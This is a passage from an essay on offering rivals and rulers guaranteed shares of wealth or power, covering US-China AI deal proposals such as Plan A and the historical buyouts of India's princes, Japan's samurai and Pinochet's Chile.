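A cheaper approach is to offer rivals some of the proceeds of AI as they arrive, rather than shares of the distant future. Some writers on AI policy want the US government to offer other states money, disaster insurance, defences against biological weapons, or monitored access to advanced American models if they accept safety rules or give up their own dangerous AI projects. These writers usually cite the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since it helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War while strengthening America's alliances.

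These writers distinguish benefits from power. Monitored access to a model is a benefit, because the United States can cut it off at any time. A copy of the model, or a veto over how the United States uses it, would change the balance of power between the two countries. A benefit is safe to give because it can be withdrawn, but this also makes it a weak inducement. If China closed its own programme in return for access to American models, it would have nothing left to withhold if the access stopped, and it might prefer to attack American data centres before that happened. Rewarding restraint can also backfire, since a state that expects to sell its AI programme has a reason to build a bigger one first.

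Plan A goes much further towards sharing control. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its AI forecasts, published it in July 2026 in the scenario *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, gives the main terms. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides' auditors could inspect. The team estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence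 would follow around 2040.

The terms are based on the assumption that each side will cheat if it can. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes how each side could undo the other's gains if the deal collapsed. Each country's rival might hold a switch that disables its new computing power, or the Americans might build data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the other.

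Plan A also has to deal with unequal growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of nine in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

China might agree because it shares American fears about AI, and because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. This fits Forethought's model, in which the weaker side is keener to sign early. The leader needs another reason to accept a tie, which in Plan A is fear of losing control of the technology.

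Other countries would get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because those countries could not do much with AI on their own. The explicit promise of wealth therefore goes to the countries that least need to be bought off.

Only the epilogue and a supplement discuss dividing space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that if people could sell their claims to galaxies, whoever was rich when AGI arrived would own most of the cosmos forever. The essay argues that this matters because resources may buy years of life as well as luxuries. It proposes banning the sale of claims or handing out most of space gradually. The supplement warns that if people expect shares to depend on bargaining power, they will spend the critical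 years trying to gain it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until superintelligence can be built safely. Existing safe applications would stay available. The agreement includes no shares of future wealth, so the powers would not have to agree on how to divide it, but each would still have to believe that the other had stopped the restricted work.

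### Compatible values and the problem of threats

Whether a division satisfies everyone depends on what each party wants to do with its share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls two sets of values resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. They could build a single society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each group would get nearly as much of what it values as if it controlled all the resources.

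Dividing territory can also work. Most people might be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority might want as much happiness as the universe could hold. If the majority took our galaxy and the minority took the others, both would get almost everything they wanted. The majority can accept this because its preferences are satiable.

Trade achieves much less when both sides have linear preferences and each wants something specific from every unit of resources. Forethought's example is two people who agree that worship matters more than anything else, but worship different gods. Neither has much to offer the other, and each would probably find it easier to trade with an environmentalist. Two states with rival doctrines of salvation could be in the same position, even though they resemble each other more than either resembles a commercial republic.

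Threats can destroy the gains from trade even where trade would work. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. A voluntary trade does not usually leave either party feeling that way.

Buying off the general looks uncomfortably like giving in to Alice's threat. The country pays him only because he could seize power, and it would be better off if he had never had the chance. Others may notice that being able to stage a coup has become valuable. A deal between two great powers is less like extortion, since each gives up something the other fears, but either could still build a weapon to get paid for removing it.

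Forethought worries about threats partly because producing suffering may take fewer resources than making up for it. Even if people used only a small part of the world's resources to carry out threats, they could cancel most of the good done with the rest. People with decent values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who are more willing. Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented threats. It says that it has not studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about threats for fear of encouraging them.

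The AI enforcement that makes promises believable could make this worse, because an AI that is certain to punish a breach of contract, even when doing so harms its owner, could be just as certain to carry out a threat.

### What an autocrat could do inside his share

If the agreement works perfectly, a dictator who receives 1% of the reachable universe cannot lose it, so nobody can stop him from doing as he likes there. He might want only palaces and leave nearly all of it unused, or he might fill it with subjects who have no way to leave and no hope that he will die. One critic of Plan A estimates that as many as 10^52 people could eventually live in such a share.

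One per cent of the reachable stars is more than a million for every person now alive, on the estimate that Bostrom and colleagues cite. If fanatics controlled that share, the result could be a catastrophe even if the other 99 per cent went well. A regime that thinks unbelievers deserve eternal punishment could build a hell and create people to put in it. Outsiders could offer to pay the regime to stop, but fanatics often refuse payment for what they hold sacred.

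A guaranteed share for a state also raises the value of a coup inside that state. If China held a guaranteed half of the future, a general who took over China would get that half without defeating the United States. The system protecting the share from foreigners would protect him too, unless the agreement made the share conditional on how the country was governed.

One proposed remedy is to let the parties divide resources as they like but ban extreme suffering everywhere. The epilogue of *AI 2040* includes universal rights, which might serve this purpose. Most rulers would give up little by accepting such a ban. For example, a general who wants palaces loses nothing by promising not to torture anyone. If a ruler refused, his refusal would be a useful warning to the others.

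Enforcing the ban would be much harder than agreeing to it. The parties would need a definition of extreme suffering that covered minds unlike any that exist now. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors expects capable AI systems could solve nearly all such philosophical problems, but concedes that making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

They would also need to see inside every domain. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a bargain in which someone in the Andromeda galaxy promises to run copies of a person on Earth. From Earth, a computer running those copies might look the same as one running something else. A ruler who planned cruelty could exploit the same difficulty, so the ban would probably need inspectors or monitoring wherever people settled. That would intrude heavily on territory the agreement had supposedly left to its owner, who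 might demand a bigger share to accept it.

Others would rather give such rulers nothing. The reply is that a ruler left out of the agreement has every reason to fight for the whole, and he may win. Suppose each unit of resources does k times as much harm in his hands as it does good in other hands. If he receives a share s, the outcome is worth

(1 − s) − k × s

and if he fights instead, with a chance p of taking everything, it is worth on average

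(1 − p) − k × p

The first is larger whenever s is smaller than p, however large k is. By this calculation, giving a monstrous ruler 1% is better than facing a war that he has a 5% chance of winning. The destruction the war would cause is a further reason to give him the share.

But the calculation averages cruelty across possible outcomes, so it will not persuade someone who thinks no agreement may license torture. It also assumes that the power-holder keeps to his share, although 1% of the universe might be enough to prepare another attempt. And if the rest of the world could contain him with 99.5% certainty, the same calculation favors refusing him 1%. The choice then depends on estimates of his strength, which he has an incentive to exaggerate.

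Deciding whom to exclude would be contentious too, because few governments would accept that their own beliefs were fanatical. The United States, which might well write the test for fanaticism, supported the Indonesian army's campaign against suspected communists in 1965 and 1966, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. Defenders of the United States say that such crimes violate liberal democratic principles, and that a free press and courts help to expose them. Communists similarly say that Stalin's crimes violated communist principles. A ban on particular acts avoids some of this argument, because it applies to every signatory whatever they believe.

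### OpenAI's abandoned cap

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their original stake. It would cost investors nothing unless the company became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 recapitalisation and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company in place of its claim on everything above the cap.

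OpenAI's investors had accepted a capped share while the enormous profits were hypothetical, and the parties rewrote the terms as those profits became easier to imagine. Forethought expects the parties to a treaty to do the same when it comes up for renewal, with new terms that reflect the balance of power then. The cap was easier to change than a treaty between armed states would be, since its parties could simply agree on new terms.

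As of October 2026, no government or laboratory appears to have offered a rival a guaranteed share of future resources. Plan A is still only a scenario, and it assumes a wise American president. Forethought suggests modest steps for the near term. Private institutions could commit to honouring small deals of this kind, and diplomats could start drafting the framework of a resource-sharing treaty.

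## India's princes and their guaranteed incomes, 1947 to 1971

OpenAI's investors had a say in rewriting their cap, but India's princes had none when the government decided to stop paying them, because they had already handed over their territories, treasuries and soldiers. Their settlement with the new Indian state is probably the largest buyout of rulers in history. It is also well documented, because the promise was written into the constitution and anyone who wanted to end it had to give reasons in Parliament.

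Under British rule, more than 500 hereditary rulers ran the internal affairs of their own states while Britain controlled defence and foreign policy. Hyderabad had about 16 million people, while some of the smallest states consisted of a few villages. *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (Shah et al., 1970), the Supreme Court case that the princes eventually brought, put the states at about 48% of newly independent India's area and 28% of its population. British authority over the states lapsed in August 1947. Each ruler could then legally join India, join Pakistan or try to become independent.

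### What the rulers gave up

Vallabhbhai Patel, the home minister, dealt with the princes through a new ministry whose chief civil servant was V. P. Menon. In August 1947 they asked each ruler to hand over control of only defence, external affairs and communications. In return, the government assured the rulers that it would respect their internal autonomy, ask them for no money, and let them decide whether to accept India's future constitution. Almost all of them signed agreements on these terms.

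From December 1947 the States Ministry pressed rulers to give up governing altogether. Eventually 216 states merged into neighbouring provinces, 61 came under central administration, and 275 combined into new unions, each with a former ruler as its ceremonial head, or Rajpramukh. Only Hyderabad, Mysore, and Jammu and Kashmir remained separate.

The assurance of autonomy therefore lasted a few months for some rulers and about two years at most for the others. The government could answer that the rulers had agreed to each change, and on paper they had. But a ruler who had signed away his foreign relations could no longer look for an ally abroad when the second request came. Fearon hoped that parties who transfer power in small steps could keep adjusting the bargain. In India only the rulers were giving up power, and each step made the next harder to refuse.

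### What they received

The covenant that created Madhya Bharat, a union in central India, had the usual terms. Each ruler received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly income for himself and his family, payable quarterly in advance. Nobody could raise or lower it "for any reason whatsoever". He kept his private property, his titles, his family's right of succession, and immunity for his past acts. Menon signed at the end to confirm that the government of India guaranteed every provision.

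Patel explained how his ministry set the amounts in a speech of October 1949, which appears in the Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1949), the record of the body that wrote the constitution. A ruler got 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's average annual revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of anything above that, up to a ceiling of a million rupees a year. The ceiling took effect at a revenue of 13.1 million:

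| State's average yearly revenue (rupees) | Ruler's yearly purse (rupees) | Purse as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 15% |
| 500,000 | 55,000 | 11% |
| 2 million | 167,500 | 8.4% |
| 13.1 million | 1 million | 7.6% |
| 30 million | 1 million | 3.3% |

Eleven rulers of major states received more than the ceiling. The Nizam of Hyderabad initially received over 4 million rupees a year, the ruler of Mysore 2.6 million and the ruler of Gwalior 2.5 million. Patel presented these larger sums as payable only for the ruler's lifetime. The ruler of Kotodia had the smallest purse, 192 rupees a year, or about 26 US dollars at the 1970 exchange rate.

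The purses together cost about 45 million rupees a year in 1949, or about 1.4% of the central government's annual budget of roughly 3.2 billion rupees. Patel expected the cost to fall below 40 million as the lifetime amounts ended. The New Zealand Press Association's *Rajahs' Purses Critical Vote In India* (1970) gave the total as 6.4 million US dollars, or about 48 million rupees, for 279 rulers, which was by then less than 0.2% of the budget.

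A prince's purse was a fixed sum rather than a guaranteed share. Prices roughly doubled between 1950 and 1970, halving the purse's buying power while the country's income grew. A percentage, like the share of copper sales that Chile's armed forces later received, would have kept its value much better.

The constitution of 1950 repeated the promise. Under Article 291, the privy purses were paid from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, without a yearly vote in Parliament, and were exempt from income tax. Article 362 required Parliament and the central and state governments to give "due regard" to the rulers' personal rights, privileges and dignities. A ministry memorandum of 1949 had listed 34 of these, including exemptions from various laws and, for some families, payment for the weddings of the ruler's brothers and sisters.

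Two other articles were less favourable to the princes. Article 363 barred all courts from hearing disputes arising out of the covenants, and Article 366 defined a ruler as a person whom the president recognised "for the time being".

### Patel's defence of the price

In his 1949 speech, which his colleague K. M. Munshi read out because he was too weak to deliver it, Patel answered members who found the purses too generous. He said that the rulers and their families had been costing their states over 200 million rupees a year, more than four times what the purses would cost. The Rajpramukh of Madhya Bharat had also handed over enough money for the interest to cover most of the purses in that union. Menon later put the cash balances that the states surrendered at 770 million rupees, enough to pay for all the purses for about 17 years.

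Patel told the Constituent Assembly that he had deliberately called the price "small". He asked members to remember how much trouble the rulers could have caused without a settlement. The rulers had done their part by transferring all their power, he said, and it would be "a breach of faith" for India not to do its own. Pattabhi Sitaramayya, the president of the Congress party, which led the government, was blunter and told the Assembly that the purses had been "a bait".

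Patel's comparison with the old spending makes the deal look a little better than it was. Many rulers faced popular movements demanding elected government, and would probably not have gone on spending 200 million a year whatever Delhi did. The comparison still gives a rough idea of how a prince might have seen the offer. If he cared only about money, trusted the government completely and had typical finances, the purse was worth about 22% of what he was used to. Such a prince should have accepted if he thought his chance of keeping his throne was lower than that.

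### The army behind the offer

Patel also told the Assembly that nothing had compelled the rulers to merge their states, and that force would have gone against the government's principles. By then India had used force, or come close to it, against two rulers who refused.

The Nawab of Junagadh, a Muslim ruler of a mostly Hindu state on the west coast, acceded to Pakistan in 1947. India stationed troops around his territory, cut off supplies and let a rival provisional government organise on Indian soil. The Nawab flew to Karachi, his administration asked India to step in, and Indian forces took over in November. In a vote the following February, about 190,000 people chose India and 91 chose Pakistan.

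The first large group of mergers, among the small states of Orissa in the east, came a month after the takeover. Patel warned those rulers that if they refused to merge and their subjects later drove them out, he might be unable to help.

The Nizam of Hyderabad wanted independence and had more means to fight for it. He was reputedly the richest man in the world, and an armed militia supported him. After a year of negotiation, the Indian army invaded in September 1948, and the Nizam's forces surrendered within five days. A government inquiry, which Delhi did not publish, estimated that between 27,000 and 40,000 people died in the violence during and after the invasion.

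The Nizam then became Rajpramukh of his own state, with the largest privy purse in India. By refusing, he had lost any chance of independence but not his income. It was odd to treat the ruler who had held out longest so generously, and it might have encouraged others to hold out if most had not already merged their states. But it also meant that a ruler who lost could still expect a comfortable life, which must have made surrender easier.

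The army made a ruler who refused to join India less likely to keep power, so his privy purse only had to be worth more to him than that reduced chance. The Indian case provides little evidence about whether money alone would have persuaded a ruler who could have resisted successfully.

### How the promise ended

Patel died in December 1950, fourteen months after his speech. The purses continued with little controversy until 1967, when several former rulers campaigned against Congress in a general election that went badly for it. That June the All India Congress Committee, the party's national assembly, passed a resolution calling for an end to purses and privileges.

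Officials met the princes' association, the Concord of Princes, at least six times between November 1967 and January 1970. The government would discuss the terms of abolition but not whether it should happen, and the princes refused to negotiate on that basis. Chief Justice M. Hidayatullah wrote in the 1970 judgment that they feared the government could break a new settlement as easily as the old one.

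In September 1970 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, asked Parliament to delete the articles that protected the princes. The lower house, the Lok Sabha, passed the bill by 332 votes to 154, eight more than the two-thirds majority it needed. (The Hindu reported 339 votes in favour, but also a margin of eight, which fits 332.) The bill failed in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, where 149 members voted for it and 75 against, a third of a vote short of two-thirds.

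That same night the president, on the cabinet's advice, signed an order withdrawing recognition from every ruler in India. The purses stopped at once, because Article 291 provided them only for recognized rulers. Princes took eight petitions to the Supreme Court as test cases.

The government argued that the purses were political pensions, not property. It held that the covenants were bargains between sovereign powers, which a later government could vary as its policy changed, and that Article 363 kept the courts out of the matter. Its moral argument, in the bill's statement of reasons, was that payments to hereditary rulers who no longer performed any function were "incompatible with an egalitarian social order". That argument has some force, given how poor India was. The rulers' subjects had also never agreed to the settlement, and in 1949 Patel himself regretted that most of the states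 had no elected legislature to consult.

The princes replied that they had given up their states in return for the purses, and that India still had the states. P. K. Deo, the former ruler of Kalahandi and a member of the Lok Sabha, had opposed the bill's first introduction in May 1970. He did so as an original signatory of a covenant on which, he said, the unification of India rested. Another member asked whether a man who received a privy purse should be allowed to object at all.

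On 15 December 1970 nine of the eleven judges found for the princes. Shah, writing for seven of them, held that the president's power to recognise a ruler was a power to identify the right person, and could not be used to leave nobody entitled to payment under Article 291. He also held that the purse was property, and that the ban on court cases about covenants did not apply because the right to the purse now came from the constitution and the covenant only fixed the amount. Justice Hegde added that the government had tried to do indirectly what Parliament had refused to do.

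Of the two dissenters, Justice Mitter thought the order unjustified but believed that Article 363 prevented the court from acting on that view. Justice Ray accepted most of the government's case.

The ruling protected the princes for a year. Indira Gandhi called an early election, won more than two-thirds of the Lok Sabha in March 1971, and had Parliament confirm its power to amend any part of the constitution. She moved the second abolition bill in the Rajya Sabha on 9 December 1971, in the first week of a war with Pakistan. In the debate on the *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), T. Chengalvaroyan supported the bill and linked it to the amending power that members had given themselves in the previous session.

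The *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (Gazette of India, 1971), which took effect on 28 December, ended the recognition of all rulers and abolished the purses, along with every right and obligation attached to them. It did not include the lump sums that Gandhi had promised in 1970. In *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993), the Supreme Court of India rejected a challenge to the amendment.

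### What the princes could have done

Signed covenants, an article of the constitution and a supreme court willing to rule against the government gave the princes more protection than most people who accept a buyout have. But all of these depended on the same state that owed the princes the money, so they raised the number of votes needed to break the promise without solving the commitment problem.

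Sriraj Meghrajji, the former ruler of Dhrangadhra in western India, tried to make the constitution's fundamental rights even harder to change. His speech *Fundamental Rights* (1968) supported his proposal that any change to them should need a referendum as well as a vote in Parliament. This would have been a sensible safeguard for many purposes, but the princes' purses probably would not have survived a referendum, since a few hundred former rulers were asking millions of poor voters to keep paying them.

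An outside guarantor would have helped more. Britain was the obvious candidate because it had protected the princes for generations, but it was leaving India and did not want to keep obligations there. Pakistan had a motive but lacked the strength, as it showed when it could not stop India from taking over Junagadh, whose ruler had acceded to Pakistan.

It was safer for the princes to hold wealth directly and rely less on a yearly payment. They kept their private property, and some made good use of it. The Maharaja of Jaipur turned his Rambagh Palace into a hotel in 1957, which gave him an income that did not depend on Article 291. He still faced taxes and land reform, like any other rich Indian.

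The princes might have exchanged their purses for cash while they still had votes in Parliament, though the terms on offer were poor. The Lok Sabha's *Privy Purses* (1969) records the debate on a resolution by Rabi Ray, a socialist member, to end the purses in return for seven years' payments or a million rupees, whichever was smaller. A ruler with 100,000 rupees a year would have received 700,000, but the million-rupee cap would have left the ruler of Mysore with less than five months' income. Still, a single payment in the bank would have answered the princes' distrust better than a refusal to discuss terms, and nearly all of them would have received more than they did.

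India had little reason to worry about its reputation either, because by 1971 there were no princes left to buy out. A government that expects to make many such offers has to keep its word to early sellers to attract later ones.

### Whether 22 years counts as success

The buyout succeeded almost completely for the Indian government, which took over nearly half the country's area, met serious armed resistance from only one of the princes it paid, and never had to give any of the power back. The buyout cost around a billion rupees over 22 years, not much more than the cash balances the states had surrendered.

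The princes did better than the ending suggests. For a ruler who values each year at 95% of the one before, like the general in the earlier calculation, 22 years of payments are worth about 68% as much as payments forever. If he had known in 1949 when the money would stop, the purse would have been worth about 15% of his old income to him instead of 22%. He should still have signed unless he thought his chances of keeping his throne were better than about one in seven.

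Many of the men who signed also died before 1971, and so received everything they were promised for themselves. The Maharaja of Gwalior, for example, signed in 1948 and died in 1961, and his son was the one who went to court. The heirs bore most of the loss, although officials had assured their fathers in writing that the purses were permanent. That is a fairly good result for a ruler who wants a comfortable old age, but a bad one for a ruler who is trying to secure a dynasty or expects to live for centuries.

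The Indian government broke its promise even though the promise was small. Salamon's point that modest promises are easier to believe assumes that a payer has little to gain by breaking them. The government saved almost no money by breaking this one, but it gained votes and a symbol. The people who broke the promise were also not the ones who had made it. They saw the purses as a leftover from an unjust system, whereas Patel had seen them as payment for ending it.

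### Japan's lords and samurai

Japan had bought out its own ruling class 80 years earlier and paid it off much faster. In 1871 the new imperial government abolished the domains of some 260 hereditary lords, after bringing about 10,000 loyal troops to Tokyo in case any of them resisted. Each lord had to move to the capital but kept a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income. The government also took over the domains' debts, to the relief of many lords, and none of them rebelled.

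The samurai, the hereditary warriors who had served the lords, far outnumbered them, and samurai stipends took up roughly a third of government spending. In 1876 the government converted all stipends, including those of the lords, into interest-bearing bonds. People with the largest incomes received bonds worth five to seven and a half years' income at 5%, so the interest replaced between a quarter and three-eighths of their former income. People with the smallest received 11.5 to 14 years' income at 7%, which replaced at least 80%. But a typical poor samurai's stipend had been so small that his interest came to about a third of a labourer's wage. He had also lost his monopoly on fighting to a conscript army in 1873 and his right to wear swords in public in March 1876.

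Several small revolts followed within months. In February 1877 samurai from Satsuma, in the far south-west, rebelled under Saigō Takamori, who had helped abolish the domains six years earlier. The lords had lost a much larger share of their income than the samurai, but they were still rich and stayed loyal. They had even pooled their bonds to found a bank, which lent the government 15 million yen to help defeat the rebels. The government printed most of the rest of the money it needed, and the resulting inflation reduced the value of the bonds that the samurai had accepted in place of their stipends.

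## Pinochet's amnesty and reserved powers in Chile

Unlike India's princes, General Augusto Pinochet could enforce his own bargain for a while, because he commanded the army for eight years after he gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990.

Pinochet led the coup of 11 September 1973 against Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president, and then ruled with a junta made up of the heads of the armed forces and the national police. The constitution he pushed through in 1980 gave him eight more years as president, followed by a yes-or-no plebiscite on another eight. He lost the plebiscite on 5 October 1988 by 54.7% to 43%. Patricio Aylwin, the candidate of the parties that had campaigned for No, won the presidential election of 1989 and took office on 11 March 1990.

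### What Pinochet and the armed forces kept

In April 1978 the military pardoned itself through Decree Law 2191. The decree granted an amnesty to everyone who had committed crimes between the coup and 10 March 1978, when most of the regime's killings took place, unless they already faced charges or a sentence. The junta said the country needed national unity as it moved towards new institutions. Amnesty International's *Legal Brief on the Incompatibility of Chilean Decree Law N 2191* (2001) reports that the decree also freed several hundred political prisoners, but describes it as a legal manoeuvre to protect the military from prosecution. The amnesty did not cover the abduction of children or the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister whom Chilean agents had killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976.

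Congress could have repealed the amnesty decree, but that would probably have changed little, because Chilean law gives an accused person the benefit of the mildest law in force since the crime. The courts could decide how broadly to apply the amnesty. In 1989 the government offered elderly Supreme Court judges generous payments to retire, and Pinochet filled the vacancies before he left office. The buyout worked as planned, probably because the judges were paid immediately.

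The second protection was the army. Under the constitution, a president could not dismiss a military commander without the consent of the National Security Council, where the commanders held half the seats. Transitional articles let Pinochet keep command of the army until March 1998.

Pinochet then became a senator for life, a position the constitution gave to any former president who had served six years. A senator could not stand trial unless the courts first found grounds to lift his immunity.

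Nine other senators were appointed. The Supreme Court chose three, the National Security Council chose four from among retired commanders, and the president chose two. All nine were chosen for the first term while Pinochet was still in office. Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the appointed senators brought the chamber to 47 members, which left the coalition two votes short of passing an ordinary law over united opposition. Most changes to the constitution needed three-fifths, or 29 votes, so the government could not remove the appointed senators without the votes of people who benefited from having them there.

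The armed forces also had their own income. A law of 1958, which Pinochet's government strengthened, gave them 10% of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks military spending, puts this at roughly a quarter of Chile's military expenditure. Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* describes how the money went into secret accounts for the army, navy and air force, and how the forces nominated a member of Codelco's board. They could also expect at least $180 million a year, even if exports fell below $1.8 billion. Congress could repeal the law, but its text was secret until 2016.

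The copper law is the closest thing in these cases to a guaranteed share, since it promised a fixed fraction of a resource regardless of the rest of the budget. The money went to institutions that still had weapons, though, and not to Pinochet personally.

### The night he lost

On the night of the plebiscite, Pinochet tried to annul the vote even though these protections already had a basis in law, except for the payments to judges, which came the following year. Kornbluh (2013) reconstructs the plan in *Oscars*, a collection of declassified American documents. The interior ministry would hold back the count, announce early results that favoured Yes, and call Pinochet's supporters into the streets to celebrate. Opponents would clash with them, the army would step in to restore order, and the government would suspend the plebiscite.

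American diplomats had heard of the plan days earlier. They warned ministers, generals and Pinochet himself against it, and asked Margaret Thatcher's government to do the same. On the night of the vote, Pinochet's government stopped releasing results, but the national police refused an order to lift the cordon that kept crowds out of central Santiago.

Pinochet then called the junta to the presidential palace at about one in the morning. On his way in, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that No seemed to have won, intending to limit Pinochet's options. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* gives the fullest account of what followed. Pinochet had a document ready for the others to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using the armed forces to seize the capital. Matthei refused twice and told him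 that he had had his chance as the official candidate. Pinochet then asked the police chief, Rodolfo Stange, and the army's own member of the junta, Humberto Gordon, who also refused.

The American agency marked this report as not finally evaluated, and its informant may have had reasons to flatter Matthei. But a separate account of the plan from a CIA informant, which Kornbluh includes, makes the broad outline fairly credible.

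Pinochet's chance of winning, the p in the acceptance condition, fell sharply that night when the police and then his colleagues refused to help. Since nobody had improved his terms, this is strong evidence that the refusals forced him out and that the guarantees alone had not persuaded him to go.

The argument that the guarantees mattered is stronger if they influenced the other commanders rather than Pinochet. The amnesty covered their men as well as his, the copper money paid for their ships and aircraft, and retired commanders from each service would sit in the Senate. Pinochet stood to lose the presidency, but the other commanders had fairly little to lose by letting an election go ahead. Matthei could therefore refuse him without putting his own service in much danger.

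The officers who most wanted to resist also seem to have feared prosecution for a crime the amnesty did not cover. In May 1988 the CIA reported that parts of the army had decided the No vote must not win. They feared above all that a civilian government would help the United States pursue the Letelier murder, along with other abuses. A Chilean court did convict Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, of that murder in 1993. The officers' fear suggests that the amnesty reassured people about the crimes it covered, but the evidence for that fear is a single, heavily censored cable.

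The guarantees may also help explain why Pinochet spent the next seventeen months preparing to hand over power. He still commanded the largest service and could have tried to act without the other services, at the risk of civil war. In 1989 his government and the opposition agreed on changes to the constitution, including 12 more elected senators, and voters approved them that July. By agreeing, the opposition accepted most of the protections for the time being. Staying on as army commander must have made defeat easier for Pinochet to accept, but the released documents do not show that he considered this.

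Most likely, Pinochet's attempt ended because his colleagues refused, and the guarantees gave them less to lose by refusing. If so, the guarantees bought off the people a ruler needed, which is probably easier than buying off the ruler.

### Enforcing the bargain from the barracks

Pinochet used his command to protect himself and his family. In December 1990, as investigators looked into about $3 million that the army had paid his son for shares in an arms company, he ordered troops across the country to their barracks on alert. When the case resumed in May 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. In 1995, President Eduardo Frei, Aylwin's successor, asked the state's lawyers to drop the case, citing reasons of state.

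But this protection had a known end date. The first criminal complaint against him that a Chilean judge agreed to investigate came in January 1998, two months before he retired from the army.

### How the courts narrowed the amnesty

At first the courts protected the military more than the decree required. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that judges should still investigate disappearances, but from 1985 it let lower courts apply the amnesty before anyone had established the facts. Carlos Cerda, a Santiago appeals judge, charged 38 members of the armed forces and two civilians over the disappearance of ten government opponents. The Supreme Court closed the case in 1986 and twice suspended Cerda for two months for objecting. In 1989 a military court used the amnesty to close 100 disappearance cases.

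Aylwin argued in 1991 that judges had to find out what had happened before they could know whether the amnesty applied. Human rights lawyers went further and said it could not cover the kidnapping of anyone still missing. The amnesty covered crimes committed up to 10 March 1978, but under Chilean law a kidnapping continues until the victim is found.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in October 1995, in a case about two people who disappeared in 1974. It agreed that kidnapping is a continuing crime but thought it very unlikely that the accused agent had kept committing it for years. In July 1999 it accepted the argument for 19 victims of the Caravan of Death, a military operation that killed or abducted 75 people in northern Chile in October 1973. Amnesty International records that five officers were arrested and charged with aggravated kidnapping.

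The amnesty decree was still law in 1999, with the same wording as in 1995, but it no longer prevented prosecutions. By then Congress had enlarged the Supreme Court and enforced retirement at 75, which removed many of the judges Pinochet had appointed. Pinochet had also left the army and was in custody in Britain.

The 1999 ruling also made it riskier to hide a body. A missing body had once made a case hard to prove, but now it exposed an officer to a kidnapping charge with no end date, while proof that the victim had died before March 1978 might bring the amnesty back. In January 2001, perhaps partly because they feared kidnapping charges, the armed forces and police gave the government information on 200 victims after talks with human rights lawyers. They listed most of the victims as thrown into the sea, rivers or lakes.

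### The arrest in London

Pinochet went to London for medical treatment in the autumn of 1998. British police arrested him in hospital on 17 October, on a warrant issued after a request from a Spanish judge who wanted to try him for crimes committed mostly in Chile. The High Court quashed the warrants against him, ruling that he was immune as a former head of state. In November the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this by three votes to two. It then set aside its own decision because Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, had not disclosed that he was a director of a charity belonging to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. The legal encyclopedia entry *Pinochet Cases* describes these events.

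On 24 March 1999, seven new judges in the House of Lords ruled in *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999). They first had to decide which accusations could support extradition. Britain extradites people only for conduct that was also a crime under British law when it took place, and torture abroad became a British crime on 29 September 1988. This excluded most of the 32 charges, because they concerned the 1970s.

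The judges then turned to immunity. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that a former head of state is normally immune for official acts. But the United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as something officials do or permit, and it requires states to prosecute suspects or extradite them. If official status brought immunity, he reasoned, no foreign court could try a torturer unless the torturer's own government agreed, and the convention would be pointless. He therefore held that Pinochet had no immunity for torture after 8 December 1988, by which time the convention bound Chile, Spain and Britain, but that Pinochet remained immune for murder. Lord Goff dissented, partly because the convention does not mention immunity and he thought states would have said so if they meant to give it up.

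The cut-off fell nine weeks after the plebiscite. The long handover let Pinochet secure his position in Chile, but it also exposed him to extradition. By Lord Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning, if he had left office within those nine weeks, Spain would have had nothing to extradite him for. One of the few surviving charges concerned a single act of torture on 24 June 1989, during the handover.

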